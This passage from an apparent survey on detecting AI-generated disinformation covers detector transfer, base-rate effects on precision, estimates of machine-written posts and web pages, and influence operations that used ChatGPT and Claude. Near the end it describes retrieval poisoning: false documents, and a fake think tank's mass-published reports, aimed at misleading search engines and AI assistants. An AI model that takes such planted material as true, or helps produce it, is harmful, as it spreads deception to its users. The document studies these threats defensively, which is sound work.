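The generated stories were mostly not false, so the results don't show that the models were worse at spotting new falsehoods than old ones. Two people checked 150 of the stories and classified 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable and 8 as misleading. They found none that was demonstrably false. A model that gave a true story a high rating was correct, even if someone had asked for a misleading story.

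Kanaan and colleagues think that recognition probably explains part of the difference. An archived claim may contain names or phrases that appeared alongside a correction in a model's training data, so the model could give it a low rating without reasoning about whether it is true. The researchers repeated the comparison without items that contained quotations, phrases such as "Says X claims" or the names of US politicians. The gaps hardly changed, at 2.22, 2.07 and 2.43. This rules out a few obvious clues, but the models may still have memorized the claims themselves.

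The models are unlikely to have simply memorised the verdicts, though, because all the archived items appeared in September 2024 or later, after Meta, Google and OpenAI had released the three models. Their training data could have included an older version of a rumour, but not a fact-check published after their release. The researchers also compared thousands of fact-checked claims from 2023 and 2024 and found that specific claims rarely recurred. Within each topic, only 1% to 5% of the 2024 claims had even a loosely similar counterpart from 2023.

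The claims did take similar forms from one year to the next. Claims that a picture or video shows some event made up 12.3% of fact-checked claims in 2023 and 14.9% in 2024. A model may therefore have learned what sort of claim fact-checkers usually reject, which would help it with a new rumour about a doctored video. It may not help with the many generated stories that resembled announcements by official bodies, a form that made up only about half a percent of fact-checked claims in 2024.

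Kanaan and colleagues do not claim that generated content is inherently more deceptive, because the two collections also differed in age, format, source and how easy they were to verify. A cleaner test would use true and false claims about the same recent events, written in the same style, with labels checked by people.

### The evidence for each kind of transfer

The losses in this table are not directly comparable, because the studies used different tasks and measures.

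| Change | Main evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| New generator | Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues: recall of 93% to 95% on Zephyr. Yuan and colleagues: 93.7% average accuracy for detectors from 2026. *When Detection Fails*: much lower accuracy on fine-tuned models. | Often good between ordinary models, poor for fine-tuned ones |
| New source, topic or format | Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues: false positives up from 6% to 40% between CNN and BBC. Sharma and Patil: losses of 8 to 36 points. | Usually worse, sometimes no better than guessing |
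| Generated to human-written falsehoods | Huang and McKeown: AUC up from 0.577 to 0.653 at best. Kanaan and colleagues: far fewer harmful actions after training. | Positive, but weak for judging articles |
| Old claims to new ones | Huang and McKeown: recall of 69.0% before 2019 and 51.9% after. Kanaan and colleagues: much smaller credibility gaps on new stories, most of which were true. | Probably worse, by an uncertain amount |

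## Detectors applied to real streams of posts

A detector's flags could be far less reliable on a real platform than on a test set, even if its error rates stayed the same. In most test sets, about half of the texts or more are machine-written. On a platform the share may be a few per cent, so the human posts that the detector wrongly flags can outnumber the machine-written posts it catches.

### How rarity lowers precision

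The detector that Macko and colleagues used on real posts shows how large this effect can be. One of their test sets, MultiSocial, consists of social media texts in 22 languages, of which 17,367 are human-written and 121,460, or 87%, are machine-written. The detector had a recall of 0.4988 and a false positive rate of 0.0108, so it flagged

121,460 × 0.4988 ≈ 60,584 machine-written texts and
17,367 × 0.0108 ≈ 188 human-written ones.

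Its precision was therefore 60,584 / (60,584 + 188), or 99.7%. Now suppose that the same detector, with the same error rates, checks 100,000 posts of which only 2% are machine-written. It flags

2,000 × 0.4988 ≈ 998 machine-written posts and
98,000 × 0.0108 ≈ 1,058 human-written ones.

Precision falls to 998 / (998 + 1,058), or about 49%, although the detector itself has not changed. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, again for 100,000 posts.

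| Machine-written share | Machine posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1,079 | 4% |
| 2% | 998 | 1,058 | 49% |
| 10% | 4,988 | 972 | 84% |
| 40% | 19,952 | 648 | 97% |
| 87% | 43,396 | 140 | 99.7% |

A base rate near 2% is realistic for some platforms. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of Reddit, cites an estimate that about 2.5% of 982,000 posts there from January 2022 to July 2024 were machine-written. It also cites an estimate of roughly 40% for news contributions on Medium and Quora, so a detector that works well on one site may be nearly useless on another. Both estimates came from detectors, so they are also subject to detection errors.

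Macko and colleagues tested their detector on five collections. The last column below shows what its precision would be if 2% of posts were machine-written and its error rates were the same as in each collection.

| Test set | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI | 51.9% | 0.25% | 99.6% | 81% |
| MULTITuDE | 74.4% | 0.93% | 99.9% | 62% |
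| MultiSocial | 49.9% | 1.08% | 99.7% | 49% |
| SemEval | 98.5% | 5.79% | 94.9% | 26% |
| MIX | 69.2% | 4.76% | 93.6% | 23% |

The detector caught nearly all of the machine text in SemEval but only half in GenAI. Its precision would still be three times as high with the GenAI rates, because precision depends mostly on the false positive rate when the target is rare.

### Machine-written posts among fact-checked claims

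Macko and colleagues wanted to find out whether people were already using language models for disinformation. They mainly used MultiClaim, a multilingual collection of social media posts containing claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. The study, which the IEEE magazine *Computer* has accepted for publication, uses posts up to March 2024.

The detector combined two copies of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, each fine-tuned on a different collection of human and machine text. It flagged a post if one copy gave a probability of 1.0 that a machine had written it and the other gave any probability above zero, so the threshold was strict for only one copy.

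The detector flagged 0.93% of the posts from 2021, 1.85% from 2023 and 2.15% from the first months of 2024. MultiClaim has around 25,000 posts for each year from 2021 to 2023, so the number flagged rose from about 230 in 2021 to about 460 in 2023.

From this, Macko and colleagues concluded that language models had generated or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts. They multiplied the share flagged by the lowest precision from their five test sets (1.85% × 0.93 ≈ 1.7%). But that precision comes from MIX, a test set in which half of the texts are machine-written. With so few machine-written posts in the 2023 data, the same error rates would give a precision of about 23%.

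The detector's false positive rate must have been lower on MultiClaim than the 4.8% and 5.8% measured on MIX and SemEval. At either of those rates, it would have flagged more than twice as many posts as it did, even if people had written all of them. Nobody has measured the rate on MultiClaim because it isn't known who wrote the posts.

A better way to estimate the machine-written share is to work back from the share flagged. If *m* is the machine-written share, then

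share flagged = *m* × recall + (1 − *m*) × false positive rate,

which rearranges to

*m* = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

With the MultiSocial rates, the estimate for 2023 is (1.85 − 1.08) / (49.88 − 1.08), or 1.6%. The MULTITuDE rates give 1.3% and the GenAI rates 3.1%, while the other two sets give impossible negative shares. The published 1.7% lies within this range because the machine text that the detector missed offsets some of its false alarms. It is a reasonable estimate but not a lower bound.

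### Is the rise real?

The evidence that machine-written posts increased is stronger than the evidence for their share in any one year. Few people had access to a capable language model in 2021, so posts from that year can serve as a baseline. If every flag in 2021 was a mistake, the false positive rate was 0.93%, and if that rate stayed the same, the additional flags in 2023 were machine-written posts. Machine-written posts would then make up about 0.9% of the 2023 posts if the detector missed none, and about 1.9% if it caught only half. The 0.9% figure is a safer lower bound than 1.7%, though it still depends on the false positive rate not having risen. Macko and colleagues suggest treating the flags from early years, especially 2019 and before, as a baseline, but they note that some of these may be correct, since translation software also leaves traces in a text.

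Both copies of Gemma also gave higher average probabilities of machine authorship in 2023 than in 2021, rising from 0.04 to 0.05 for one copy and from 0.27 to 0.36 for the other. The copies were trained on different collections, so a quirk of one collection is unlikely to explain both increases. But both started as the same model and may make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated detectors would be. Macko and colleagues used the averages to estimate that at least "1.5% to 15%" of the 2023 posts were machine-written, but that tenfold range is too wide to show how common such posts were.

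A change in the mix of posts could also produce a rise. The detector flagged 4.7% of the Polish posts and 4.2% of the French ones, well above the average. It also flagged 0.64% of posts from X (formerly Twitter), 1.29% from Facebook and 1.5% from Instagram. If it flagged 4.7% of Polish posts and 1% of all others every year, and the Polish share of the collection grew from 5% to 25%, the overall share flagged would rise from 1.2% to 1.9% with no change in how people write. Macko and colleagues do not break the yearly figures down by language, so this remains possible.

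Their data on the 2024 US election are stronger in this respect. They sampled up to 10,000 posts a month from a collection of election posts on X, and the share flagged rose from 0.44% in January to 2.39% in early November. All the posts came from one platform, and the share also rose among English posts alone, so changes in platform or language cannot explain the rise. But the subjects people wrote about surely changed as the vote approached, and the kinds of account may have too.

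The differences between languages are harder to trust than the change over time. Macko and colleagues ignored confident flags from one copy of Gemma in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, because its false positive rate on labelled texts in those languages had exceeded 10%. But a false positive rate of 5% in Polish would have passed this check and could account for all of the flagged Polish posts. The exclusion also made the rule stricter in those four languages than in the rest. In another collection, of Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, the detector flagged over 10% of the French posts, about 4.7% of the English ones and under 0.5% of the Arabic, Hebrew and Hindi ones. The stricter rule may have lowered the Arabic figure, but it did not apply to Hebrew or Hindi.

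### What a flagged post says about disinformation

All of these figures concern authorship, not truth. MultiClaim does include the fact-checkers' verdicts, and the detector flagged 1.36% of the posts rated false and 0.76% of those rated true. The comparison means little, because only 786 posts were rated true and the detector flagged six of them.

There are so few true posts because fact-checkers can check only a small part of what people post and mostly pick claims that are spreading fast or look suspicious. The share of machine-written posts in MultiClaim is therefore not the share on any platform, and it could rise just because fact-checkers became more interested in posts that looked machine-written. Macko and colleagues accept that their results do not show significantly heavier use of language models for disinformation than for legitimate purposes, but they regard the fears of misuse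 as justified and see the election and Gaza data as a possible sign of propaganda. To confirm that it was propaganda, somebody would have to find out who was behind the flagged posts.

### Correcting the count

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) also used an early baseline, but much more thoroughly and for web pages instead of posts. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 copies of the public web made between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran an open version of Pangram on every page, but ran Binoculars on just the English ones because it had caught only 15% of machine text in a test on other languages.

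The researchers assumed that machine-written pages were very rare before 2022, so they used those years as a control period to estimate how often each detector wrongly flagged human text (its false positive rate). They estimated recall from four labelled collections. Their statistical model let the false positive rate vary with language, length, type of website and how well connected the site was, and let it shift after the control period. A single rate would not have been enough because accuracy depended on the、type of site. Pangram, for example, made fewer mistakes than Binoculars on government and university sites but more on commercial ones. The final estimates include the uncertainty in all these rates, which Macko and colleagues' single multiplication leaves out.

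The corrected share of pages with text that a model had generated or edited was close to zero before 2022 and about 24% in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The uncorrected count of Pangram's flags was substantially too high in the early years. Even after correction, the 2019 estimates ranged from 0.8% to 4.9% across six groups of sites, sorted by how well connected they were. Older software may account for some of this, but some is probably remaining error. An error of two or three percentage points matters little to an estimate of 24%, but it would obscure the whole signal in MultiClaim.

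The method should also work for posts if researchers have posts from before 2022 written in similar circumstances. The 24% figure cannot be applied to posts, however, because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which would exclude most social media posts. The share also varied among web pages, from 11.6% on the best-connected sites to 27.5% on the least connected.

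### Generated campaigns planted in real streams

Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, looked for micro-campaigns, which are small coordinated bursts of machine-written messages. The method uses who posted each message, when, and what else was being said, all of which a detector ignores if it judges posts one at a time. To test the method, Grimme generated messages with GPT and placed them in streams of real ones.

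Planting, which Antonakaki and Ioannidis also used on Telegram, lets researchers test detectors despite the shortage of confirmed campaigns. In 2022 Pohl, Assenmacher, Grimme and colleagues proposed a related method in *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*. They suggested assembling artificial campaigns from the building blocks of original ones, because platforms' rules prevented researchers from sharing complete data. Planting is more realistic than an ordinary test set because the surrounding messages are real and can greatly outnumber the planted ones, which brings the base rate closer to a realistic level. However, the labels are certain only for the planted messages. If the stream dates from after 2022, some of the messages labelled human may also be machine-written, and a detector that flags them will be wrongly marked as mistaken.

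Grimme's method first scores every message with a detector. A detector based on RoBERTa did best of the approaches tested. The method then groups the scores by user, by period and by topic. The grouped scores showed clear patterns on the planted campaigns.

A worked example shows why grouping can succeed where single verdicts fail. Take the MultiSocial error rates again and imagine 10,000 accounts with 20 posts each. Machines write everything for 200 of the accounts and people write everything for the rest, so 2% of the posts are machine-written and about half of all flags on single posts are wrong. Now flag an account only if at least five of its 20 posts are flagged. If the detector's mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that this happens to a human account is

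Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.0108^*k* × 0.9892^(20 − *k*), summed from *k* = 5 to 20,

or about one in 500,000. For a machine-run account, with 0.4988 in place of 0.0108, the chance is over 99%. The rule would find about 199 of the 200 machine-run accounts and almost certainly accuse nobody else. A detector that misses half of all machine-written posts has become an excellent detector of accounts.

The weak point is the assumption that a detector's errors on one person's posts are independent. Someone who habitually writes stiff, formal prose or posts through translation software may be flagged repeatedly. Suppose the false positive rate is about 1% because the detector flags nearly everything written by 1% of people and nothing by anyone else. Then 98 of the 9,800 human accounts would pass the threshold along with the 199 machine-run ones, and a third of the accusations would be false. Grouping by user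 removes random errors but leaves the systematic ones concentrated on the same people, so its value depends on how a detector's errors are distributed among people, which few benchmarks report.

Grouping posts by time and topic helps against an operator who uses each account only once or twice. On a topic with 1,000 posts an hour, 2% of them machine-written, the same detector would flag about 21 posts in a typical hour, give or take four or five. A campaign that added 100 generated posts in one hour would add about 50 flags, far more than the normal variation. One that added five posts an hour would add only two or three flags, which is within that variation. Grouping is therefore better at detecting large, simultaneous campaigns, and an operator could avoid detection by posting slowly. It also doesn't identify which posts belong to a campaign. In the 100-post example, about 20 of the 70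 or so flagged posts would have been flagged anyway.

Grimme then applied the method to real posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of machine-written content, along with coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. This fits Macko and colleagues' finding for the same election. But these posts contained no planted campaigns, so there is no list of true campaigns to check the results against, and recall and precision cannot be calculated. Success with planted campaigns shows that the method finds campaigns of the size, pace and style the researcher chose, but real operators may use other models, edit the output or post more slowly.

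Other explanations for the election result are also hard to exclude. More people were using chatbots for ordinary writing by late 2024, so the share of machine-written posts would probably have risen even without any campaign of this kind. Supporters of a candidate coordinate openly, and thousands may react to a debate within minutes, some with a chatbot's help. Even if the method correctly found that 50 accounts posted machine-written messages on one topic in one evening, investigators would not know whether the accounts belonged to a foreign agency, a party's volunteers or a company selling shirts. Running the method on posts from an election before 2022 would show how many machine-written campaigns it reports when there could have been hardly any. To confirm a particular campaign, investigators need evidence from outside the text, such as shared payment details or login records.

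### Comments that change the subject

Another approach examines how a comment changes a conversation instead of trying to determine who or what wrote it. Roberts and Krykoniuk (2026), in *AI is making disinformation harder to spot*, present it to general readers as a way to catch disinformation now that models write fluently. Disinformation campaigns often steer a discussion towards a more divisive subject, and a reply that does this can stand out even if its wording does not. In one of Roberts and Krykoniuk's examples, someone remarks on how often the UK replaces its foreign secretary, and a reply calls Ukraine's president a tyrant who bans the opposition.

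The researchers tested the idea on real comments in an earlier paper, *Developing a discourse space for analysing online discourse*, by Krykoniuk, Hopkin-King and Roberts. They collected the comments a visitor would see first, with their replies, from under 50 BBC News videos that appeared on YouTube in 2023. They paired each comment or reply with the message or video title it responded to, which gave 1,684 pairs. A researcher rated every pair from 1 (the reply stays on the subject) to 5 (the reply abandons it) and recorded which of 25 features the reply had. Of the replies that derailed the discussion, 65% did not follow logically from the previous message, 36% brought in an unrelated issue as a distraction and 20% contained a personal attack.

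The automatic system in *Using LLMs to identify discourse derailment as a potential cue for disinformation* (Krykoniuk, Hopkin-King and Roberts, 2026) uses a language model to write several replies that one might expect to each message. It then compares the actual reply with these, and a large difference suggests derailment. The system came close to the level of agreement between human raters, but it relied on different cues, which introduced some bias. News Arena's *Beat AI disinformation easily now* (2026), a reworded version of an article by Roberts and Krykoniuk, reports that the system correctly identified derailing comments about 77% of the time, roughly twice as well as systems that judge the sentiment of individual words.

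The test used real comments, but nobody established that any of the commenters belonged to a disinformation campaign or that what they wrote was false. People also go off topic for many innocent reasons, and some replies only seem off topic. Under a video about Al Gore's climate predictions, one person wrote that Gore had always been wrong, and another answered that he had been right about "manbearpig". This looks like nonsense unless the reader knows the episode of the cartoon *South Park* in which Gore warns people about that creature.

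Base rates matter here too. Suppose that one comment in ten derails the discussion, and that the system catches 77% of those and wrongly flags 23% of the others. Among 1,000 comments, it would flag 77 that derail the discussion and 207 that do not, so only 27% of its flags would be right. Perhaps a handful of those 77 comments would be malicious. Roberts and Krykoniuk therefore propose the system as an early warning that directs moderators to a conversation, where trained people make the decisions.

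## How real campaigns have used generative models

Most synthetic benchmarks assume that a malicious user uses a model to write a false article and that a defender has only the text to judge. These assumptions can be checked against known influence operations, which are organised, usually covert efforts to shift opinion. In several of these operations, people wrote much of the material, much of it was not false, and the operators also used the model for office work.

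### A propaganda site before and after GPT-3

In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, revealed that a Russian operation owned DCWeekly.org, a site that looked like an American news outlet but had invented journalists. The site gave false stories a respectable-looking source and helped to spread over a dozen of them, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts.

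The rest of the site was probably there to make it look real. At first the operators copied articles, largely from the partisan US site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with DC Weekly's. Later they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with the slant they wanted.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) dates the change to 20 September 2023. From that day, web searches for the site's sentences no longer found identical text elsewhere, and one article contained a leftover note naming GPT-3 as its source. Other notes described the desired slant, such as favouring Republicans over Democrats, or scored a source article for importance. The operators had apparently used a model to choose material as well as rewrite it.

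The researchers had downloaded the site's records before the BBC's report, so the exposure could not have affected the data. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, about 94 a day. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. The comparison excludes the two months just before the switch, when the site was unusually quiet, because including them would have exaggerated the increase.

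They also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. A program estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the researchers calculated the article's entropy,

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share belonging to topic *i*. Entropy is 0 for an article on a single topic and rises as the article divides more evenly among several. The average was 0.29 before the switch and 0.45 after it. But this average measures how many topics a typical article mixes, not how many the site covers. A site with 28 articles, each wholly about a different topic, would have an average of 0. The change of sources is better evidence of greater breadth, since the operators could now use mainstream articles that did not already have the right slant.

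Guns and crime also became more prominent, even after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. They acknowledge that this shift could have been an unintended effect of the new method, and that other changes inside the operation could have helped raise output.

Finally, they randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period for a survey of 880 US adults. Reading an article from either period substantially raised agreement with its main point. The older articles had a slightly larger effect, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The older articles were copied from other outlets, so the survey compared GPT-3's rewrites with published partisan journalism, not with the operators' own writing.

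A veracity detector would have been poorly suited to DC Weekly, because most of the site's articles were slanted versions of existing news. If 20 of its 22,889 articles carried an invented story, that would be fewer than one in 1,000.

### Dark Clark: a research centre run from Russia

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that worked through seemingly independent people and organisations. OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to both campaigns. The Russian campaign, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", targeted Latin America. Its operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there, but they also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

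The operators controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on relations between India and Latin America. Using the invented name Mia Clark, they hired, paid and directed local researchers. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*). The researchers seem to have written most of the material themselves. OpenAI believes they worked in good faith and did not know who employed them (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

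The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. The exceptions included forged documents, which the operators passed off as leaks, and scripts for fake audio. According to Antoniuk, some of this material later appeared online, and a few of the campaign's false claims became so prominent that fact-checkers examined and officials denied them.

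In reports to their superiors, which OpenAI saw, the operators claimed to have posed as education officials in Lima, Peru, in May 2026 and emailed schools with instructions to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda has long used to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. They said some schools complied and sent back photographs. OpenAI confirmed that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

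If the schools did hold the events, newspaper reports that they took place were true. The deception concerned who had asked for the events, and a detector would not have found that in the article's text.

OpenAI rated the campaign 5 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads into public discussion. It was the first campaign at that level that OpenAI had disrupted. OpenAI based the rating partly on press coverage it could check, which is more reliable than the operators' own claims because they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

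Such boasts make it harder to establish who the users were. They wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and used VPNs to disguise their location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. They also claimed credit for some earlier work by Politology, a network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, including an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both. Still, the reports linked Russia to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

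### Bogus Bylines: invented journalists in real outlets

The Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines", offered editors articles about the conflict between the US and Iran under the names of seven invented journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles in English, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles in about a dozen small and medium outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). That is fewer than seven a month, about as many as a busy freelance writer might produce, whereas DC Weekly published that many in a day. ChatGPT probably helped these operators more by making their English fluent than by increasing their output.

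The Iran-based network also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), the comments portrayed the US as aggressive, Israel as an unreliable ally and Iran as a victim resisting pressure. Fact-checkers can't label such opinions true or false.

The comments attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the comments 2 on the Breakout Scale and the articles 4. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't measure how many people read an article.

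Much of the published evidence came from data about the accounts rather than from the text they produced. The ChatGPT accounts appeared to originate in Iran, and their users wrote mainly in Persian. One of the invented journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, was presented as an American freelance writer, but Instagram's account information placed him in Iran, and X's showed that his account connected through a West Asian version of its app. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a company running campaigns for hire, but could not identify the company.

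Another Russian operation exploited real reputations instead of inventing new ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations found at least three of its current and former experts among the institute's affiliates, and none of them had heard of it. Much of the academic work on the site appeared to be copied and credited to the wrong people. A copied paper can be entirely accurate, so a veracity detector might correctly find nothing false in it.

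### AI-generated misinformation in the UK

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examines individual items instead of campaigns. The fact-checking charity and the University of Westminster analysed 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered content from January 2025 to March 2026. People in the UK had seen these items tens of millions of times in total. The analysts judged that 94 gave a substantively false or misleading impression and the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate.

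They then assessed each item's potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as violent unrest, financial loss or damage to health. They judged that 46 items had substantial potential and 66 had little or none. At least 48 items were therefore substantively false but unlikely to cause any of these harms. Detecting one of those 48 would raise a detector's recall on a benchmark as much as detecting a fake that could start a riot.

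The classification concerns potential harm, not harm the researchers observed. Full Fact also describes the collection as a snapshot, so the figure of 46 out of 112 should not be generalized to all AI-generated content. The collection is more useful as a guide to the formats used, which Full Fact lists as videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots. The list does not include written news articles, the usual material of synthetic benchmarks.

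### More material, uncertain influence

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but doubts remain about whether these campaigns change public opinion. DiResta's examples go well beyond writing articles. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles.

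DC Weekly supports the first half of this assessment, at least on quantity. The second half is harder to settle because the available measures don't show effects on opinion. Views and followers measure possible exposure, and the Breakout Scale measures spread. Participants in the survey about DC Weekly read articles only because researchers had asked them to.

Propaganda campaigns may not even aim to change opinions. The introduction to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), an interview with two Clemson researchers, describes Russian operations as trying to change what people talk about more than what they believe. The researchers had tracked invented stories about Zelenskyy from a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 as they spread through social media and into Google searches. An argument about whether he owns a yacht could serve such a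 campaign even if most of the people arguing reject the story, a result that would count as a failure in a persuasion experiment.

Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, emails examples of its own fakes to hundreds of media and fact-checking organisations and asks them to investigate, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. A published correction would expose the fake to people who might not otherwise have seen it. VEX-Bench, which rates how much work an article appears to create for fact-checkers, does not measure this benefit to the operator.

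Campaigns have still found it harder to reach people than to produce content. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of influence operations, told reporters in 2024 that AI helped operators with volume and translation but not with distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 covert operations, and those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

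### Benchmarks and campaigns compared

The table compares a typical benchmark of generated news with these campaigns. A benchmark score is "too high" if detectors would probably do worse on the campaigns' material, and "too low" if defenders would have a better chance than the score suggests.

| Feature | Typical benchmark | Documented campaigns | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One article | A network of websites, invented people and outlets | Too low for finding a network |
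| Truth of the content | A false claim with a known label | Much opinion, slanted news and real research, with some inventions | Irrelevant where nothing is false |
| Languages | Mostly English | English and Persian, with further targets in Latin America and Europe | Probably too high |
| Human editing | Little or none | People write much of the material, and a model may polish it | Too high for provenance detection |
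| Format | A written article | Also comments, forged documents, audio and video | Too high for short comments, irrelevant to audio and video |
| Distribution | None | Real newspapers, hired staff, forged emails | Irrelevant |
| Evidence that led to discovery | The text | Account data, locations, leftover notes, false credentials | Too low for investigators with such data |

A defender has many chances to detect a network. The seven invented journalists averaged about 14 articles each. If a provenance detector caught only 20% of such articles, and its misses were independent, it would flag at least one of a writer's 14 articles about 96% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁴). However, a single flag would not prove much, because an honest freelance writer might also use a model to polish their English.

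The row on truth applies to more than the Iranian comments. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. A real resident could honestly make the same complaint, but these accounts were only posing as residents. A different paper also called *Generative propaganda*, based on interviews in Taiwan and India, found that deception was not the main reason for using AI. Creators in India often made their use of it obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks, so a provenance detector would have given their audience no new information.

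Many detectors do worse outside English, as Binoculars did in Visokay and colleagues' test. The effect of human editing is less certain, because polishing by a model can leave strong traces and it is unclear how much of the wording the Iranian operators changed. A provenance detector should report a human author for the articles by the Social Research Center's staff, but that correct answer would not help anyone find the campaign.

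The number of people who see a video can understate how far its claims spread. In October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a US Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who asked one of these tools about Talarico could have encountered the accusation without seeing the video.

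### Which cases come to light

A company that runs a model can report only the misuse it catches on its own products, and operators who run an open model on their own computers leave no record with any such company. The known cases are therefore not a random sample. Even the most striking finding about "Dark Clark" may partly reflect how OpenAI learned of it, because an operator who has ChatGPT write a report to a superior gives OpenAI a description of the campaign, while one who only has it correct a paragraph reveals much less.

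Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT for performance reviews as well as for posts. Such internal documents may keep turning up partly because OpenAI catches a larger share of the operations that write them. Suppose that 100 operations use ChatGPT, 30 of them for internal reports and 70 only for editing text. If OpenAI catches 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, it finds 18 operations from the first and 7 from the second. Internal reports would then appear in 72% of known cases but only 30% of all cases.

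Even when an operation is caught, investigators can see only part of it. OpenAI did not see its models produce most of Dark Clark's campaign material, but the operators could have used another company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked people whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. Investigators have also found invoices showing that Politology paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, although nothing ties those accounts to Dark Clark.

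OpenAI also chooses what to publish, and it has a reason to show that it catches misuse and a direct interest in the debate about data centres. These interests don't make its findings false, but they make outside checks valuable. NPR, for example, identified two outlets that had carried the Iranian articles, Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos. Such checks may have become harder in the US. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the State Department have all cut offices that shared information about foreign operations with companies.

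Outside researchers also miss things. They dated DC Weekly's switch to GPT-3 partly from leftover notes that more careful operators would have deleted, and fact-checkers are more likely to examine items that many people have seen. Companies and outside researchers miss different things, so a pattern that both report is more credible than one that only a company has reported. Both have reported the use of false fronts, but so far only company reports show the dominance of internal reports.

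### Preparing for uses not yet seen

Researchers who simulate misuse can reply that a test based only on known cases would always be out of date, because operators change their methods. A defender who waits for a documented example of each new method starts preparing only after operators have begun using it.

Two cases support this reply. In January 2023, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* identified long propaganda articles as a likely use of language models. It described an earlier campaign in which Russian military intelligence used invented journalists. That campaign collapsed after the supposed journalists began to plagiarise one another and an editor asked about it. A model that can write or reword an article removes much of the need to copy. The first known article from "Bogus Bylines" appeared two and a half years after the paper.

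The other case concerns texts written for machines. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* showed in 2023 that false documents could mislead a question-answering system that retrieved them. In August 2026, Orr Bueno described the Hanover Institute for Public Policy in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*. The institute looked like an American think tank, but a marketing firm had set it up on behalf of Israel's government. It published more than 100 reports in just over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

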